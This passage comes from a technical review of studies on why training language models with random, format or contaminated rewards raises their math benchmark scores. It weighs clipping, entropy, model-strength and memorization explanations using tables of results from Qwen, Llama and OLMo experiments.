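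The training runs are better evidence. Models trained without clipping often improved, which should not happen if the gains required clipping. Chen and colleagues also tried stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 whatever the limit. The untrained model scores almost as high with a better prompt, so a successful run may mostly recover accuracy that a poorly suited prompt had suppressed.

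### Does lower entropy raise accuracy?

Chen and colleagues propose a different role for clipping, which is to reduce the model's entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible responses $y$ to a question $x$:

$$H=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

An even choice between two responses has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90-to-10 choice has an entropy of 0.33. A common approximation predicts that random rewards leave entropy unchanged, because the rewards are unrelated to how likely a response is. It ignores clipping and the small second-order effects of each update.

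Chen and colleagues include both. Without clipping, they find that the expected change in entropy after one update is approximately

$$-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2,$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Phi$ depends on how uneven the model's choices are. For two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$,

$$\Phi = 1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

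Entropy falls when both probabilities lie between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises when the choice is more lopsided. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, $\Phi$ is −0.76, so even unclipped random rewards tend to make the model less certain. Chen and colleagues estimated that $\Phi$ was negative for 358 of 500 training questions. As expected, entropy rose in their unclipped runs.

For clipped training, they derive an upper bound on the change in entropy. Clipping adds a term to this bound that is negative under suitable conditions. In their experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping, which agrees with the rise in average token probability that Shao and colleagues measured. Both groups find that clipping makes the model more deterministic, but they disagree about whether this explains the gains.

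Two results from Chen and colleagues suggest that lower entropy does not explain the accuracy gains from random rewards. In their runs without clipping, accuracy could improve while entropy rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, clipping lowered the model's entropy, but accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

Lower entropy helps when the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the rest. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100%, but a model that started at 40% would fall to zero. Training with random rewards could therefore help a model on easy questions and harm it on difficult ones.

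Training on confidence alone tests the entropy explanation more directly. Chen and colleagues describe work by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who trained models to lower the entropy of their tokens, without checking any answers, and reported substantial gains. This shows that lowering entropy can be enough to improve performance in some settings. But a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that rewards a model generates for itself, including confidence, eventually led to collapse in longer training on large question sets. The audit by Chandak and colleagues is also a reason to be cautious about the size of such gains.

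### The reward-misalignment model

To explain which models benefit, Chen and colleagues compare the credit that correct answers should receive with what they get from coin flips. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. A perfect verifier gives those 12 a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.75, so each correct rollout is 0.25 above it, and together the correct rollouts receive a credit of 3. (The model leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

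Now let coin flips reward seven correct rollouts and one wrong one. The mean is 0.5, and the correct rollouts receive a total of $7 - 12\times0.5 = 1$. If the coin flips instead reward five correct rollouts and three wrong ones, the total is −1, and the update pushes against correct answers as a group. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall from the ideal credit the damage, which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. With $n_c$ correct rollouts out of $G$, its average and variance are

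$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

When 8 of 16 answers are correct, the average damage is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. When 14 are correct, the average falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to 0.66. Training should therefore be steadier for a model that answers most questions correctly. Chen and colleagues also prove that, once most answers are correct, more of the damage comes from cases where unrewarded correct answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones. They conclude that stronger models are more likely to improve.

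The conclusion does not follow from the formulas. The average damage and the ideal credit both equal $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, so subtracting one from the other leaves correct answers with an average credit of zero, however strong the model is. The formulas can explain why a strong model fluctuates less, but not why its accuracy goes up. They are also symmetric, so a model that gets 4 of 16 answers right should be as steady as one that gets 12 right.

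The experiments offer some support for the conclusion itself. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply, a kind of failure that clipping is meant to prevent. The model also improved with clipping. When they trained it on the AIME problems, accuracy rose steadily in the early epochs, as it did for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. They plot QwQ's gains but don't state their size. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not see similar gains.

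Chen and colleagues present these results as evidence that the effect does not depend on contamination or on Qwen's mathematics models. QwQ is not fully independent evidence, since Qwen's developers made it too. Chen and colleagues are also inconsistent about the Llama model. They call the Llama family uncontaminated in the appendix, but write in the main text that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

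The Llama model's starting score may also have been low because the model ran out of tokens before finishing some answers. Xin and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek also trained on R1's outputs. It scored 60.1% on MATH-500 with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 88.1% with about 8,000. A model like this can gain many points just by finishing more of its answers. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the Llama model's responses ran out of tokens.

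*Mirage or Method?* offers a related explanation, that the unusual effects appear when a model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. Under this explanation, the effects depend on the match between model and task rather than the model's general strength, so the same model could benefit on one kind of problem and not on another.

### Algorithms without the clipping rule

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by changing the algorithm in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025). They used random rewards, for which the true gradient is zero, to check whether an algorithm follows that gradient. They compared GRPO and its predecessor PPO with RLOO and REBEL, which do not clip. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. REBEL compares pairs of responses and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference in their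 rewards.

When Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained with random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left its accuracy roughly flat, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. With correct rewards, RLOO and REBEL improved accuracy.

Oertell and colleagues also tested the algorithms without language, by giving them a repeated choice between two options with the same expected reward. A basic policy-gradient method showed no preference, but GRPO came to favor whichever option was more likely at the start. This supports the claim by Shao and colleagues that GRPO can favor likely choices without any useful feedback. The seed whose performance fell is evidence against their further claim that this bias reliably improves Qwen's mathematics.

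Chen and colleagues point out that the language-model experiments used different training questions, a limit of 1,024 tokens, a smaller batch and one fifth of the learning rate. A low learning rate makes a flat curve more likely, but it cannot fully explain the contrast between algorithms if GRPO's curve moved so much under the same settings.

Chen and colleagues also say that Oertell and colleagues blame evaluation artifacts, but the conclusions Oertell and colleagues state up front are about the algorithms. The argument that poor evaluation inflated the gains comes mainly from the audit by Chandak and colleagues.

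### Why a format reward needs no such mechanism

The dispute concerns random rewards only. Let $h$ be 1 if a response has some habit, such as a boxed answer, and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside clipping and the division by the standard deviation, the average push toward that habit is proportional to its covariance with the reward $r$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}[hr]-\mathbb{E}[h]\,\mathbb{E}[r].$$

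This is zero for every habit under a random reward. Under a format reward, it is positive for the required form and anything that tends to accompany it. With Qwen's default prompt, 78.9% of the untrained mathematics model's responses had an answer the extractor could read. If exactly those responses received a reward of 1, a readable response would have an advantage of about +0.52 in a typical group, and an unreadable one about −1.93. The reward would therefore reinforce readable responses from the first update, even without a bias in the algorithm.

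The same push reaches habits that often accompany a readable answer, such as avoiding repetition and perhaps reasoning in code.

Xin and colleagues tested whether the gains from their combined format and length reward depended on clipping. All their runs made one update per batch, so in principle clipping never applied. But the program that generates responses and the program that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which could still trigger clipping. They therefore repeated the run with clipping turned off. The model averaged 55.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 56.8% in the original run and 36.6% before training, so clipping contributed little or nothing to the gain. They did not train on random rewards, so their result does not settle the dispute between Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

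### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for random-reward gains make different predictions, several of which have failed.

| Explanation | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens good habits | Clipping makes likely tokens more likely | Held in both groups' experiments |
| Clipping strengthens good habits | Gains disappear without clipping | Failed in many individual runs |
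| Clipping strengthens good habits | Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves reliably with clipping | Failed with some seeds |
| Lower entropy raises accuracy | Accuracy rises as entropy falls | Failed on hard training problems |
| Stronger models benefit more | Strong models improve and weaker ones do not | Held for the few models in the test |
| Gains are a random walk | Accuracy stays flat on average across seeds | Held for RLOO and REBEL, uncertain for unclipped GRPO |

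A random walk most easily explains why accuracy rises with some seeds and falls with others. It doesn't easily explain why accuracy often rose in Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, because a random walk should lower accuracy about as often as it raises it. The low starting accuracy may explain these gains. If an unsuitable prompt makes the model repeat itself or leave its answers unfinished, many different changes to the model could disrupt that behavior, and few could make it worse. Random updates would then tend to raise accuracy at first and stop helping near 70%, with or without clipping.

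None of these studies tests that idea directly. Researchers could test it by training with random rewards from a prompt with which the model already scores about 69%, using many seeds and the same number of updates with and without clipping. If the low starting point explains the gains, accuracy should stay flat or fall on average. A consistent rise only in the clipped runs would support Shao and colleagues.

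Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers studies up to September 2026, consider the cause an open question. They list contamination as a third candidate, alongside clipping and model strength. Contamination and clipping can also act together, since clipping would favor likely responses, including memorized answers.

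## Tests on unseen problems and on models with known training histories

If a model's pretraining data included a test's questions and solutions, reinforcement learning could raise its score just by making the model more likely to repeat them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* presents this as the main reason random and wrong rewards improve Qwen's mathematics scores. The paper first checks the models' outputs for traces of common tests, then repeats the reward experiments on new arithmetic problems.

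### Finishing a question from its opening words

The researchers cut each test question off partway and let the model continue the text. In one MATH-500 question, the task is to count the integers $n$ greater than 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. The first 40% of the question ends before $2^{24}$ appears, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word from that opening and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B invented a different question about divisors.

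The table shows how often three base models completed a question exactly after seeing its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME rows are the most persuasive, because the questions are of the same kind and differ mainly in date. The contrast is hard to explain unless the older questions were in Qwen's training data. The newer Qwen3 base models show the same pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions, but the version trained further after pretraining completed only 7.4%, so a low rate does not prove that a model was never trained on a test.

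There is less evidence that the models memorized the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question's text, but once it restores the missing text, it can solve the question in the ordinary way. It solved 72.2% of the questions when given the full text. At that rate, the restored questions would account for about 39 of the 53.6 percentage points. The rest could come from memorized answers, nearly exact completions or guesses. Guessing does happen, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 15.0% right from the same partial questions.

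### Recall or a bad template?

When the researchers repeated the spurious-reward experiments on MATH-500, random and wrong-label rewards again improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 50.6% with its chat template and 72.2% without one, and training mostly restored the higher score. The researchers interpret the improvement as recall of memorized material, but correcting a template mismatch could also help on unfamiliar questions.

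If the template mainly blocked recall, it should reduce accuracy by a larger proportion on the leaked tests. We can check this with the baseline scores in the table, which give the untrained model's average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

| Test | No template | Chat template | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.5% | 48.8% | 71% |
| AMC | 49.5% | 35.3% | 71% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 11.5% | 63% |
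| AIME 2025 | 6.9% | 3.5% | 51% |
| MinervaMath | 11.4% | 8.9% | 78% |
| LiveMathBench | 9.5% | 5.8% | 61% |

Proportionally, scores fall about as much on the last three tests, where the researchers found no sign of leakage, as on the first three. These figures are rough, especially for the two AIME tests with 30 questions each, but they do not suggest that the template lowers scores mainly by blocking recall of memorized answers. In points, the loss is far larger on MATH-500 (about 20) than on LiveMathBench (about 4). Training that merely undid the template's effect would therefore produce its largest point gains on the leaked tests, even if recall played no part.

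### New arithmetic problems

The researchers wrote a generator called RandomCalculation to produce arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It builds an expression with $i$ steps by joining two shorter expressions, whose steps total $i-1$, with a randomly chosen arithmetic operation. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

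The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592 for one five-step problem, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers rewarded closeness instead. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the example above, an answer of 8586 earns almost the full point. An answer of 8600 earns just under half a point, because it is off by more than 1 but close in relative terms.

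The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems. With the closeness reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. An inverted reward, given for wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never surpassed its best of 16 attempts, even with the closeness reward, and spurious rewards left it worse than before training.

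Some of the Qwen runs with uninformative rewards produced small, unsteady gains, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format. This is plausible because the model can raise its score just by finishing with a number. A response with no readable number presumably scores nothing, while a rough estimate can score almost half a point. The gains faded on the ten-step problems.

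The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But their two experiments also test different skills. MATH-500 requires a model to set up a problem and usually reach a short, exact answer, while RandomCalculation requires a long series of exact calculations, at which Qwen may be much weaker.

The researchers explain the effect with Shao and colleagues' argument that clipping favors likely tokens, which doesn't require the model to have memorized the problems. In a sample of 100 problems from each test, the model before training assigned high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers and much lower ones to those in its answers to ten-step RandomCalculation problems. A model can also be confident because a problem is easy. If the clipping argument is right, random rewards should help on new problems that the model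 usually gets right, such as the shortest ones in RandomCalculation, but the researchers trained only on problems with five and ten steps.

They also compared the wording of responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take the higher figure as a sign of recall. But in a long calculation, one different intermediate result changes all the numbers that follow, which alone could explain the lower overlap on RandomCalculation. The overlap between two responses from the untrained model would have been a useful baseline.

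### Gains on tests from 2025

Xin and colleagues reported gains on three supposedly uncontaminated tests. These gains are relevant to this account because two of the tests, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, came out after the model. The third, MinervaMath, is older. Xin and colleagues treat it as clean because of the completion results above, but *Spurious Rewards Paradox* classified some of its questions as leaked.

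These gains also depend on the starting prompt, the Qwen template. The table's last column gives the untrained model's accuracy without a template, as measured in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. All figures come from a single attempt per question.

| Test | Untrained | Format | Format and length | Correctness | Untrained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
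| MinervaMath | 7.4% | 16.2% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Average | 5.2% | 14.6% | 18.8% | 16.3% | 12.8% |

With the last column as the baseline, the average gain from format alone falls from 9.4 points to 1.8, and the gain from correctness falls from 11.1 to 3.5. The untrained model was probably lucky on AIME 2025, where it solved five of the 30 questions in that column's single attempt but averaged about two over 16 sampled attempts. Using sampled averages for all three tests gives a baseline of 9.3% and a gain from format of 5.3 points. The baselines and the trained scores also come from different evaluations.

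Leaked answers cannot explain gains on questions written after the model's release, but an unsuitable template can. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correctness produced at most small gains on AIME 2025.

### OLMo checkpoints throughout training

Outside researchers cannot check what was in Qwen's training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* therefore uses OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Pretraining covered 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. A shorter stage called mid-training then used selected material, including the GSM8K training questions and similar arithmetic.

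The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and held back 200 for testing. Each training run started from one of 37 checkpoints and applied 500 GRPO updates with either correct or random rewards. They used four seeds per checkpoint for correct rewards and eight for random ones. The table shows four of the checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best score, random rewards |
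|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

The researchers describe three stages. A "dormant" checkpoint improves with neither correct nor random rewards, a "receptive" one improves only with correct rewards, and an "autodidactic" one improves even with random rewards. The first two labels fit the results well, but the third describes something that happens only sometimes during mid-training. The mean gain from random rewards exceeded 10 points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints. Across all 96 random-reward runs from these checkpoints, average accuracy rose from 18.5% to 22.2%. Fifteen runs finished at 50% or higher, and another 20 reached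 that level but finished below it.

The model cannot have memorized the answers to newly generated problems, so leaked answers do not explain the 15 successes. The researchers also wrote questions about invented people and the cities they live in, with the necessary facts in the prompt. The best run with random rewards reached 81% on these questions, but the average fell at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, including a drop from 55% to 18% at the first.

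Results from the newer OLMo-3 give better support for the third stage. At the last checkpoint tested, random rewards raised its average arithmetic score from 30.0% to 47.7%, and four of eight runs gained more than 10 points. SmolLM2, a smaller model, gained little from random rewards at any of the four checkpoints tested.

### What "reachability" measures

The researchers use these results to define a model's reachability, the best average score that further training can achieve from a given checkpoint under set conditions:

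$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A}\ \mathbb E_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the checkpoint, $\mathcal A$ is any permitted training method, $B$ is the training budget, $U$ is chance factors such as the seed, and $J$ is the test score. Two checkpoints can have the same score but different reachability. OLMo-2 scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining. Training with correct rewards then raised the earlier checkpoint's score to 5.3% on average and the later one's to 31.1%.

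Random rewards are meant to show how much a model can improve without feedback on correctness. The mean gain from them is a lower bound on that improvement. Reachability is defined as an average over seeds, so the best of eight runs, which the researchers plot prominently, does not estimate it. Picking the best run also requires an answer key, which brings back some of the information that random rewards leave out.

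### Two checkpoints, identical rollouts

Chen and colleagues attribute gains from random rewards to stronger models producing fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. To test whether this is enough to explain the gains, the researchers generated a fixed set of rollouts from the last pretraining checkpoint and another from the first mid-training checkpoint. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same coin flips to assign rewards, and ran each combination 16 times.

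| Rollouts from | Model trained | Before | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from both sets, even though the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both models. This suggests that the gain depends on the model being trained as well as on the quality of its rollouts. The result does not refute Chen and colleagues' analysis, which concerns models that learn from their own current outputs.

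The 80.0% came from a single run. Without it, the mean gain in that row would be 0.4 points, and the median run finished slightly below its starting score. Only one of the six statistical tests planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that when both models trained on the pretraining checkpoint's rollouts, the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed more, whether up or down, but the tests did not confirm that it improved more. This experiment used no clipping, which is further evidence that large gains do not always require it.

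The choice of answer extractor also changes the comparison. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining often answered a question and then invented another, and the extractor could pick up a number from the second one. When the researchers ignored everything after a new "Question:" label, that checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%, which reversed their ranking. In this comparison, training then lowered the pretraining checkpoint's score and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to about 39%. Up to half of the pretraining checkpoint's 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may therefore come from learning to stop after the answer.

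The mid-training checkpoint's improvement did not come from following the format better. Before training, the checkpoint used a hash-mark or box marker in 93.5% of its responses, although few of its answers were correct. After training, only about half of its responses had a marker. In the checkpoint scan, all 15 successful random-reward runs scored below 50% when an answer had to follow the hash marks on its own line, and 11 scored zero. The model may originally have written a number after the marker before working out the answer, in which case abandoning the format would have helped it reason. The researchers do not test this explanation.

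### Training on random tokens

The third experiment varied the prompts used in training with random rewards. All runs started from the checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5% on the arithmetic test. Four of the five kinds of prompt included an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after hash marks, while the fifth consisted entirely of random tokens.

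| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and original question | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and question with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
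| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, the model reached 68.5% in one run without seeing any real questions during training. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation. However, the mean score with the instruction was 3 points below the starting score. The instruction made large changes more likely, and more of them were losses than gains. Scores changed by more than 10 points in half of the 32 runs with the instruction and random tokens, but in none of the runs with random tokens only.

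The researchers suggest that the model uses information in the instruction. A simpler explanation is that training affects behavior most in contexts similar to those seen in training. The test prompts contain the same instruction, so the effects of training with it carry over to the test. Training on strings of random tokens also changed the weights, but had little effect on how the model answered math questions. The researchers removed the mathematical part of the instruction and the request for a format together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

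Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.3% to a mean of 50.8% with the instruction and random tokens, and one of the eight runs reached 91.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's mean fell from 25.5% to 16.6%, although its best run reached 64.0%.

### How far the accounts agree

The evidence for the contamination account comes from Qwen models on tests they had probably seen, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Even there, contamination alone does not explain the results. Qwen2.5-7B also completed many MATH-500 questions from memory, yet Shao and colleagues found that it improved with every reward except the random one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the same model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, but learned nothing when half did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Contamination may have made Qwen more tolerant of bad rewards, but most of the rewards still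 had to be correct.

The evidence against contamination comes mainly from OLMo models and synthetic arithmetic problems. Those problems were new, but OLMo-2's mid-training had included similar ones, and large gains from random rewards also first appeared at that stage. A model that has learned a method for school arithmetic can apply it to new numbers, so its training history matters even if it hasn't memorized the answers.

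On new arithmetic problems, the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. In both, correct rewards worked much more reliably than random ones, which gave unstable results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* treats that instability as a failure to improve, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* emphasizes the runs that succeeded. If one run in six reaches a high score, as in OLMo-2's mid-training, an experiment with three runs has a better than even chance of producing no high scores.

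The accounts are compatible if random updates sometimes disrupt a habit that was keeping the model from using what it had learned. What Qwen had learned could include both memorized MATH-500 solutions and ordinary mathematical skill, but OLMo's gains on new problems would have to come from skill. Researchers could separate the effects of memorization and skill by mid-training two copies of OLMo on the same data, with a test's questions and solutions added for only one copy. If memorized answers matter, random rewards should help that copy more than the other on the leaked test, but help both about equally on a new test of the same difficulty.
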